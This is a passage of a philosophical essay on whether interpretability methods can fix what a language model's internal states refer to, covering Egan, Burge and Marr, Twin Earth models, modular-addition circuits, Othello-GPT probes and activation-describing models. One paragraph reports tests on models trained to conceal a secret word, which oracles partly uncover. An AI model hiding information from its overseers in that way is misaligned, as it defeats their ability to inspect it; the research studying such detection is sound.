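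Egan calls the vectors the mechanism's mathematical content, and the hands, cups or ships its cognitive content. Only mathematical content belongs to what she calls the theory proper. In Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the theory proper has three parts:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes;
- the algorithm, with the internal structures and processes that carry it out;
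- facts about what those structures regularly vary with in their normal surroundings.

Cognitive content is part of the gloss. It connects the mathematics with the capacity the theory is meant to explain and helps people keep track of what happens at each stage of the computation. It can also stand in for details that nobody has worked out yet.

The facts limit which glosses are acceptable. Nobody could justify describing a device's states as representing share prices unless the states changed with those prices. But the facts usually permit several descriptions, and Egan thinks the choice among them depends on what someone wants to explain. A biologist studying how frogs survive may say that a frog's brain state represents a fly, while one studying how frogs' eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan doubts that teleosemantic theorists can settle which description is correct without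 saying what the description is for.

Twin models can differ in the third part of the theory proper. A full account of the model from Earth could include the fact that its water direction is active on text by people whose lakes contain H₂O. The account of its twin would mention XYZ instead. Egan's view therefore lets researchers include the origin of the training text in their analysis, but as an ordinary fact about the model's surroundings. On this view, once researchers have stated that fact and described the mechanism, they have nothing further to discover about what the direction represents.

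Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan in denying that there is any meaningful question about the content of the states that theories of vision describe. Egan thinks he overlooks the purpose of the gloss, which is to show that a theory answers our original question of how people see what is around them. A theory that mentioned only calculations would leave this unclear. Similarly, someone who asks how a model answers questions about water will want to know which part of the calculation has to do with water.

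### The dispute over Marr's theory of vision

Egan developed her position in a dispute about the work of David Marr, who proposed an influential theory of vision in a book published in 1982. The first step in Marr's theory is a filter that finds sudden changes of brightness in the image on the retina. Its formula is

∇²G ∗ I(x, y),

where I(x, y) is the brightness at each point, G blurs the image slightly, and ∇² measures how sharply the rate of change is itself changing.

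Suppose one row of the image has brightness values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Without the blurring, the filter adds the values of each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. The results for the four inner points are 0, 40, −40, 0. They change from positive to negative where the brightness jumps, and Marr's theory uses such sign changes to locate possible edges.

Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory gives visual states wide content. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which in simpler words are:

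1. Marr's theory describes visual states in terms of what they represent.
2. What they represent depends on the physical things that normally cause them.
3. If other things had normally caused them, they would have represented those things instead.
4. Other things could have caused exactly the same events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
5. So two people could be physically identical but have visual states that represent different things.
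6. The theory classifies some visual states by what they represent.
7. So the theory can classify the states of physically identical people differently.

Burge's example involved thin shadows and cracks of the same size. Shadows normally cause a certain visual state in one environment, and cracks normally cause it in the other. Burge argued that the state represents shadows in the first environment and cracks in the second.

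Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 by rejecting step 2. He proposed that the state has the same content in both environments, covering both cracks and shadows. Nothing inside either perceiver distinguishes a crack from a shadow, so this broader content fits what both can do. It is narrow because physical duplicates would share it.

Egan rejects step 1. Marr said the formula precisely specifies what the retina does from a computational point of view, and the formula refers only to brightness. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) adds that Marr named some early structures "edges" and "bars" but warned that individually they don't reliably match anything physical. Later processes group them by position, length, width and orientation. The computation is therefore the same in both of Burge's environments, and the theory can distinguish states without content. When theorists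 do assign content, Egan expects it to be wide, because they want to explain how people learn about their surroundings.

Egan also uses a story to argue against Segal's solution. A theorist has written a textbook about a visual mechanism whose states track edges on Earth. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism track shadows. A publisher wants one edition for both planets, so the theorist writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. But this content is still wide, since the states might track something else on a third planet. The new edition also sells badly on Earth, because readers there want to know how they see edges and now need an appendix to find out.

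The label "watery liquid" has the same weakness as "edgedow". It fits both twin models, but not a third model trained on text whose writers used the same strings for something that wasn't a liquid. This need not be a problem for a researcher who only wants to compare the twins.

Egan's reading of Marr is open to dispute. Marr said that the most abstract level of a theory should explain what a system computes and why, but the formula covers only the "what". *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* notes that Marr never gave a systematic account of this level and argues that the leading philosophical interpretations are all inadequate. Egan's distinction between theory and gloss could still be useful in interpretability even if Marr didn't have it in mind.

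### One probe in two environments

Applying the three positions to a probe makes them easier to compare. Suppose engineers on one planet photograph pavements and mark each picture 1 if it shows a crack and 0 if it doesn't. They run the pictures through an image model and train a probe on its activations. On another planet, pavements never crack, but overhead wires cast thin shadows on them, and engineers there mark pictures 1 if they show a shadow and 0 if they don't. By coincidence, the two sets of photographs match pixel for pixel, and the marks match too. Both groups use the same model and training procedure, so they get the same probe, which gives a new photograph a score of 0.9 on either planet.

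Now suppose that the new photograph comes from the first planet, and the dark line in it is really a shadow.

| | What a high score means on the first planet | What it means on the second planet | Is 0.9 a mistake for this photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | There is a crack | There is a shadow | Yes |
| Segal | There is a crack or a shadow | There is a crack or a shadow | No |
| Egan | "There is a crack", as a gloss | "There is a shadow", as a gloss | Yes, if the job is to find cracks |

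Burge and Egan both count the score as a mistake, but Burge judges it by what normally causes high scores on the first planet, and Egan by the engineers' task. If the engineers sent their probe to the second planet to map overhead wires, Egan would let them change the gloss at once. Someone who follows Burge would first have to decide when the new surroundings had become normal.

### A network that adds modulo 113

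Egan's position is clearest on mathematical content, and interpretability has a good example of it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, had learned to add modulo 113. The transformer receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

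The network treats numbers as positions around a circle, like hours on a clock. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network then works roughly as follows:

1. It turns the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these to get the position of the sum, using the identities
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
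3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, gets a total score of 5. The answer 38 gets 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97. A single frequency would separate the right answer from some wrong ones much less clearly. For example, frequency 14 alone gives 37 a score of 1 and 38 a score of 0.71.

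Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task use a different method. They called the method above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Pizza networks average the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) treats two mechanisms as computationally the same if they compute the same function with the same algorithm. Clock and pizza networks share only the function, and researchers had to look inside the networks to learn this.

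Twin networks share both the function and the algorithm. Suppose someone on Earth made the training table to count days in a 113-day cycle, and someone on Twin Earth made an identical table to count cabins on a wheel. The gloss would be about days in one case and cabins in the other, but both networks would add modulo 113 by the same method. A researcher who worked out that method on Earth could apply her result to the other network without checking who made the table.

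### What the Twin Earth argument leaves untouched

Putnam's argument depends on something in the speaker's surroundings that could be replaced without anyone noticing. It works for water, elms and bridges, but not for the number 37, which is the same on every planet. Facts about the strings themselves are also the same for both twins, such as whether a bracket is still open, whether a token has appeared before, or where it comes in the passage. Replacing the water in the lakes with another liquid therefore would not affect researchers' claims that a circuit copies an earlier token or matches brackets.

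However, a different example can change what the numerals stand for. Imagine a planet where people write "1" for two, "2" for four and so on, doubling each number modulo 113. The whole addition table would still be correct. For instance, "1 + 1 = 2" would mean that two and two make four. A network trained there would be identical to the one on Earth and would also add modulo 113, but its token "1" would stand for two instead of one.

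Grammatical descriptions also depend on a system's surroundings. Egan describes two identical answering machines, one made for single people and one for the Isle of View Hotel. The first says "I love you" and the second says "Isle of View". The sounds are the same, but linguists would give them different grammatical structures. A sentence has the same grammatical number on Earth and Twin Earth, but its number could differ on a planet where people used the same strings with "-s" marking politeness instead of the plural. Researchers can therefore ignore the local chemistry when they study a model's grammar, but they still make assumptions about the language of its training text.

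Even the mathematical description is partly the researcher's choice. We could say that the network combines rotations of a dial instead of adding numbers, and the formulas would be the same. Egan accepts that mathematical content has a practical rationale too, because scientists choose descriptions from functions they already understand well. But any mathematical description that fits one twin also fits the other.

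### Whether the internals settle what a system computes

Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, challenges the assumption that physical duplicates must perform the same computation. He describes an electronic device with two inputs and two outputs, all between 0 and 10 volts. If both inputs are 7 volts, the first output is above 5 volts and the second is between 2.5 and 5. If we count anything above 5 volts as 1 and anything below as 0, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, the binary numeral for two. Under this rule the device adds binary digits. But if we draw the line at 2.5 volts, the same outputs count as 1 and 1. The device then computes a different function, in which each output is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

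The voltages fit both descriptions. Shagrir argues that the device's task determines which description gives its computation, and that we identify the task partly by content. Identical devices with different tasks could then compute different functions. This is a difficulty for Egan, who wants the computation to be settled before anyone adds a gloss. Shagrir says in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan has yet to give her view of such cases.

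This difficulty does not make the difference between H₂O and XYZ matter to the computation, though. Shagrir holds that only formal features of content affect the computation, such as which objects belong to the same class. Suppose a brain cell fires at a low rate for green objects and at a high rate for red ones. The computation would be the same if the low rate went with round objects and the high rate with rectangular ones. Replacing H₂O with XYZ also leaves the classes unchanged, because the same passages are still about the local liquid.

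### Face cells and the case for real content

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's standards for what belongs in a scientific theory but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of brain cells that help monkeys recognise faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell's response was close to a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights differed from cell to cell.

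Suppose a face were described by only one shape number, 3, and one appearance number, 5. A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and a cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 5. Both cells compute a weighted sum, so Heemskerk argues that the scientists distinguish them by content, with one representing shape and the other appearance. Location doesn't distinguish them, because the brain areas in the study contained some cells of both kinds.

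One could reply that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it does. The weights describe how the cell responds to features of faces, and unless we say which features, we learn little from them about how monkeys recognise anyone. Similarly, the strength of each feature in a sparse autoencoder comes from the same kind of sum with different weights, and an account of a circuit that gave only the weights would be hard to connect with anything the model does.

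Egan already includes facts about what a cell's activity varies with in the theory proper. Heemskerk thinks this is too loose. People's faces and hands usually appear together, so the activity of a cell that responds to faces will also vary with the presence of hands, even though hands play no part in recognising faces. He would count only information that the rest of the brain can extract from the cell. Scientists can often read more from a cell than the brain can, just as a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

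Heemskerk's argument is convincing for precisely defined features such as the height of the eyes. But he also accepts Egan's requirement that a change in content must change what the system does or how it does it. He imagines that all faces become flat and each gives off its own sound instead. A monkey's face cells would then either fail or need a new way of working. Nothing like this happens when XYZ replaces H₂O, since the twin models do the same things in the same way. Heemskerk even treats "face" as a gloss in Chang and Tsao's study, which gives technical definitions of shape and appearance but not of a face. By his standards, a theory of a language model could include "responds to the token 'water'" but not "represents H₂O rather than XYZ".

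### Whether a gloss can be wrong

Interpretability researchers regularly reject labels as mistaken. One example is the label "references to coffee", given to the feature that also responded to "coffin". But if content is only a gloss, it may seem that nobody can get it wrong. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan's gloss as something that helps with our projects "but does not describe anything real".

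Egan can agree that this label was wrong. It implied that the feature's activity correlated with mentions of coffee, which was false regardless of what anyone wanted to explain. Labels based on one collection of texts are wrong in the same way when researchers use them to describe a feature's activity in general. A researcher can also be wrong about how the model uses a feature.

A state can be wrong even when its label is good. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, says that we commonly use content to assess states for accuracy. For example, a mechanism that normally helps us find edges may respond to a shadow in poor light. It performs the same calculation as always, but this time it does not help us see what is there. We call this a misrepresentation because we already take the mechanism's task to be seeing what is there.

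The adding network can make mistakes too. If it answered 36 to 100 + 50, we would normally say it had added wrongly, even though its inputs and outputs would perfectly fit some other function that gives 36 for that pair. Egan allows for idealisation in saying which function a device computes, so she can still call the network an adder that made an error. That judgement depends on the task as well as the network's behaviour, and it is the same for twin networks, whose training tables set the same task.

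The objection is strongest when two labels fit everything the model does equally well. Suppose one researcher says that a direction represents H₂O and another says it represents watery liquid. They know the same facts about the model and its training text, but the first wants to explain how people on Earth learn about their lakes from the model, and the second wants to compare the model with its twin. Egan would accept both labels. Anyone who insists that only one can be right needs to justify that with a theory of content.

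## Whether the structure of representations can pick out what they refer to

If a theory of content relied only on what is inside a model, researchers wouldn't need to find out who wrote its training text. The obvious basis for such a theory is structure. If the relations among a model's directions for "water", "ice" and "wine" mirror those among water, ice and wine, that may be enough to make the "water" direction about water.

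### When mirroring counts

Philosophers call this kind of mirroring a structural correspondence. It is a way of pairing internal items with external ones that preserves a pattern of relations. If *f* is the pairing, *R* an internal relation and *S* an external one, then for any internal items *a* and *b*,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

The two relations can be quite different in kind. Each place cell in a rat's brain is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so a pattern of joint activity corresponds to a pattern of distances. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether language models could represent things in this way.

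Mirroring cannot be enough by itself, because almost anything mirrors something. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog still does not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore keeps Shea's requirement that the system exploit the correspondence, and splits it into two conditions:

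1. **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing has to respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing.
2. **Success relevance.** The system's success at its task has to depend on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. The frog's success does not depend on asteroids.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. In a study by Merullo and colleagues that Williams describes, a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital by adding a certain vector to its activations. When the researchers added the same vector to an activation that would otherwise have produced "China", the model produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the vector cannot be the whole mechanism.

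The second condition is harder to test because it depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write. Williams thinks that training history determines which task the model has, and Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to training history in a similar way in their argument about post-training.

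A model's activations may also mirror patterns in how people use words, and may mirror the world only because those patterns do. Williams suggests testing which correspondence a model exploits by adjusting its activations to fit one structure more closely than the other and seeing which change improves its performance more. This is possible where the two structures differ, for instance if people mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital. Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They pushed activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming each city's country. But they did not run the same test for patterns of word use, and they scored answers by geographical truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

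### Othello-GPT and its board

Games allow cleaner experiments because researchers know exactly what process produced the training data. For this reason, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) created Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*, and it is Goldstein and Levinstein's main case study. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The main version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each given as a list of at most 60 tokens, one for each disc played.

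On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the model had not simply memorised games.

The researchers wrote a program to work out the board from each list of moves, which supplied the labels for the probes. The 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came from nonlinear probes. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26% of squares on an untrained network, and linear probes were wrong about at least 20% even on the trained one. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. The method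 worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could also change the state of a square by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, which left only 0.10 errors per case.

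Later findings make it less clear that the model relies on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues themselves noticed that, from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read all 64 squares correctly. A 2024 study of the model's internal calculations described them as "bags of heuristics". One such heuristic might be that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on those two squares probably belong to the opponent.

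Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several kinds of Othello model further on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and usually different answers when the positions differ. On scales where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 when the positions matched and 0.62 when they differed, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a model to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

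These models may therefore use a structure coarser than a board. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe cannot show which description of the game the model uses if several can be read from the same activations.

### The same moves from a different process

Even if a model relied on every square, that would not settle what the squares are. In a world where nobody has invented Othello, two supermarket chains could be competing for 64 towns with codes from A1 to H8. A regulator keeps 38 ordered lists of towns. A chain may open a shop in a new town only if, on at least one list, an unbroken run of its rival's shops lies between the new shop and one it already owns. It then takes over every shop in any such run.

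Suppose the lists match the rows, columns and diagonals of an Othello board, except for diagonals too short to trap a piece on. At the start, the first chain owns the shops in D4 and E5, and its rival owns those in D5 and E4. One list contains C5, D5 and E5 in that order, so the first chain can open in C5 and take over the shop in D5. Its only other options are D6, E3 and F4. These four options match the opening moves in Othello, and all later moves match as well.

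A record of where the chains opened shops would be a legal Othello game, and a model trained on 20 million suitable records would be identical to Othello-GPT. The probe output that Li and colleagues read as "D5 is black" would then mean "the first chain owns the shop in D5". C5 and D5 might be hundreds of kilometres apart. The interventions would work equally well, because changing the owner of a shop changes where the chains can open new ones. Both models are sensitive to the same internal relations, and how well each model does depends on how well those relations match the process that produced its data.

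A smaller change to how Othello is played would have changed the results of probing for "black" and "white". Suppose that players turned over every disc on the board between turns, so that the player about to move was always white. The lists of moves would stay the same, but "white" would now mean what Nanda and colleagues called "mine". Except in games where someone has to miss a turn, Li and colleagues' linear probes would have been almost perfect with their original labels.

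A defender of structural correspondence could say Othello-GPT represents only what the game and the supermarkets have in common, which is 64 places, each in one of three states, connected by 38 lines. That is a reasonable account of narrow content. But someone who says the model represents discs and not shops has to mention where the lists of moves came from. They came from a program that followed the rules of Othello, and no physical discs were involved.

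### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probes reached an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) of 0.911 for places around the world and 0.835 for historical figures' years of death, but only 0.359 for places within New York City. In a smaller model, fixing the activity of a single neuron changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

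The probe needed coordinates to produce a map, and these came from DBpedia, a public database. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to put that country's places in the right direction from everywhere else but in the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

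Fitting the probe to different coordinates would produce a different map from the same model. Imagine a planet that is a mirror image of Earth, where people say "east" for what we call west. They could have written exactly the same text as we have. If we measured their longitudes using our convention for east and west, every longitude and every weight in the longitude probe would have the opposite sign, but the R² would not change. The places don't have to exist either. A 2012 paper by Louwerse and Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

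Text about nearby places may be enough to produce such results. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a model learned where places were relative to one another, and a nonlinear probe could then recover their coordinates. The researchers trained the probe on the true positions of 90% of the places and tested it on the rest, so they again supplied the frame that turned the model's relations into positions.

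*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested whether Gurnee and Tegmark's results require a language model. It used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers summarising which other words tend to occur near it. Predicting coordinates from the average of the vectors for the words in each place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for the subjects of particular Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79 on the places they covered. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.9 on the same places, with a typical error of 758 km rather than 2,448 km.

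The word vectors contain clues to location that do not amount to a map. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western ones were closer to "purdue" and "ucla". Most of the variation in coordinates is also between countries, so always guessing the average position for a place's country would score about 0.96. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

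Barenholtz's results show that Williams's rival explanation, that models mirror patterns of word use, is a serious one. But Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack maps, and Llama-2 ordered places within a country somewhat better than the word vectors did. Evidence from other spatial tasks is mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues decoded the positions of objects and report, based on interventions, that models use this information. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found little coherent spatial organisation in models without special training.

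### Newman's objection

The supermarkets and the mirror-image planet are examples of a general problem. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if all we know is that some things stand in some relation with a certain structure, we know almost nothing, because such a relation exists whenever there are enough things.

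Suppose a model's activations for Lisbon, Paris and Moscow have scores of 1, 2 and 3 along a certain direction, matching the cities' order from west to east. We can also define a relation that holds from a spoon to a song, from the song to a cloud, from the spoon to the cloud, and between no other pair. If we pair Lisbon's activation with the spoon, Paris's with the song and Moscow's with the cloud, the order of the scores matches this relation exactly. The claim that the scores mirror some relation among things in the world therefore implies only that the world contains at least three things.

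Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, denies that this objection affects language models. One reason is that similarity between activations is measured in a fixed way, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. But this restricts only the relation between activations, and Newman's argument relies on an invented relation between things in the world. Søgaard also requires the relations in a model of the world to be ones that people can recognise, such as distance or being a kind of something. This excludes the spoon, the song and the cloud, but not XYZ. XYZ freezes, quenches thirst and fills lakes on Twin Earth just as H₂O does on Earth, so its relations are equally recognisable.

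The exploitation requirement is a better answer to Newman. Mentioning a spoon could not explain why a model gives good answers about European cities. However, exploitation isn't purely structural. Williams says that success relevance depends on facts outside the model, including its environment and the tasks people give it. A theory that includes this requirement therefore falls under the first of the three views, on which causes and training help to fix content.

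The requirement also has trouble distinguishing H₂O from XYZ, as selection does. If a researcher carried out Williams's experiment and adjusted a model's activations to better match the relations among H₂O, ice and thirst, their match to the relations among XYZ, its frozen form and thirst would improve by the same amount.

Shea adds that the correspondence must explain the system's success directly, without relying on another correspondence. But "it matches the relations among watery liquids" explains the success of both models at least as simply as an explanation that names the one liquid involved in producing each model's training text. Søgaard reports Egan's objection that choosing the direct explanation seems to depend on practical considerations such as simplicity. If so, the choice between "H₂O" and "watery liquid" would depend on what the researcher wants to explain, as Egan says it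 does.

### Matching one model with another

Some researchers look for the missing connection in similarities between models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they represent things more similarly, even if some learn from text and others from images, and converge on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings, the lists of numbers that models produce for passages of text, from one model's space into another's without examples of the same passage in both.

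Such translation is possible because an item's similarities to other items can be enough to identify it. Suppose that in one model the similarity is 0.8 between "water" and "ice", 0.5 between "water" and "wine", and 0.2 between "ice" and "wine". A second model has three unlabelled vectors, with a similarity of 0.5 between *p* and *q*, 0.8 between *q* and *r*, and 0.2 between *p* and *r*. The only pairing that preserves all three numbers matches *q* with "water", *r* with "ice" and *p* with "wine". Real methods pair thousands of items, and the similarities match only roughly between models.

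Yuan and Søgaard (2025) applied this idea to Othello. They trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They call matching these features without paired examples "unsupervised grounding", and report up to 99% accuracy.

Matching is not always this successful. In a 2018 paper, Hartmann and colleagues investigated why English word vectors produced by different algorithms were so hard to align. Models could also become alike for more than one reason. Barenholtz used static word vectors to predict Llama-2's activations for place names, then removed the predictable part. It made up at most a third of the variation in the activations, but removing it lowered the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Much of what the word vectors and the language model share could therefore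 come from patterns in what people write, rather than from both representing the same reality.

Even perfect convergence would not reveal what twin models refer to. The similarities between directions are the same in both models, so matching pairs each direction with its counterpart. The water direction on Earth is paired with the water direction on Twin Earth, and if Putnam is right about the twins, the first is about H₂O and the second is about XYZ. The same would happen if people on Twin Earth spelled all their words differently. The method would translate their word for XYZ as "water", which would be useful to a visitor from Earth but would get the reference wrong by Putnam's standard.

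Adding an image model would not help much either. Photographs of lakes on the two planets could be identical pixel for pixel, so a text model from either planet would match both planets' image models equally well. An image model trained on photographs of Earth's lakes is causally connected to H₂O, but that connection comes from where people took the photographs, and a researcher cannot discover it from how well the text and image models match.

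Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of reference. Weak reference connects a model's representations with some other representation of the world, such as an image model's, and strong reference connects them with the world itself. Søgaard claims empirical support for at least the weak kind. Twin models have the same weak reference, so any difference between them concerns strong reference. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that relations among words leave open how any of them connects with something outside language.

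Søgaard also argues against relying on history alone. Suppose two models learn from the same text, which includes the sentence "Benny slams the door". One predicts "door" because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first seems to understand the word better, although both have the same connection to the people who wrote the text. This is a good reason to include internal structure in a theory of content.

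A second argument would count against any difference between twin models. Søgaard imagines developers giving a language model further training on human feedback that happens not to change any of its weights. On a view that ties reference to such training, the resulting chatbot would refer to things and the original would not. As people copied both models across the internet, some of the identical copies would understand language and others would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. It would be strange for identical copies to differ in their abilities, but if reference is like the value of money, as Cappelen and Dever suggest, they could still differ in what they refer to. Søgaard's preferred position lets chains of communication help fix what some words refer to, especially proper names. Two identical models could then refer to different people by "Benny" if the writers of their training text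 had known different Bennys.

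## Whether a model's own description of its activations settles the reference

If the relations among a model's activations can't determine whether its water direction is about H₂O or XYZ, we might try having a model describe the activations in English. In several recent methods, a describing model receives an activation and writes a sentence about it. Language models also write labels for autoencoder features, but they base those labels on texts that activate the feature. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one of the newer methods and says that it "does speak for itself". A sentence containing the word "water" looks much more like a report of wide content than a probe's score of 0.73 does, but it is about a liquid only if the describing model's word "water" refers to one, which may depend on how that model acquired the word.

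### Answering questions about activations

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA. They gave a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained another model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the first model was using. They knew the right answers from the instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describing models on a wider range of questions. Their activation oracle is a copy of the model it describes, with some extra training. To use one, a researcher would:

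1. run a text through the described model and record one or more activations *v*;
2. write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation;
3. add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder, after the oracle's second layer;
4. let the oracle write its answer.

The third step rescales *v* to the length of *h*, using the formula

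h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 2), then v/‖v‖ is (0, 1), and the result is (3, 4 + 5) = (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: Pan and colleagues' questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations the oracles received. In each case the training signal was the text that counted as the right answer.

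Karvonen and colleagues ran one test on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the models being described had learned biographies of invented people. The oracles received activations from a text that gave only a person's name and had to answer questions about details such as the person's favourite food. They were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

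An oracle might also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Text inversion can't fully explain the results on secret words and biographies, since the answers never appeared in the text. An activation may also be related to water even if the oracle doesn't mention water. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

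### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for them by training two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor produces a new activation from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, so a description gets a high reward if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score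 is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Both models begin as copies of the described model, but an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the pair on summaries of texts. To get these summaries, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read each text. This first stage gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

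The descriptions are somewhat connected to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description mentioned rabbits before the model wrote the line. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so they don't seem to contain a hidden code. But many of the descriptions' claims about the text were false, and the proportion stayed about the same throughout training.

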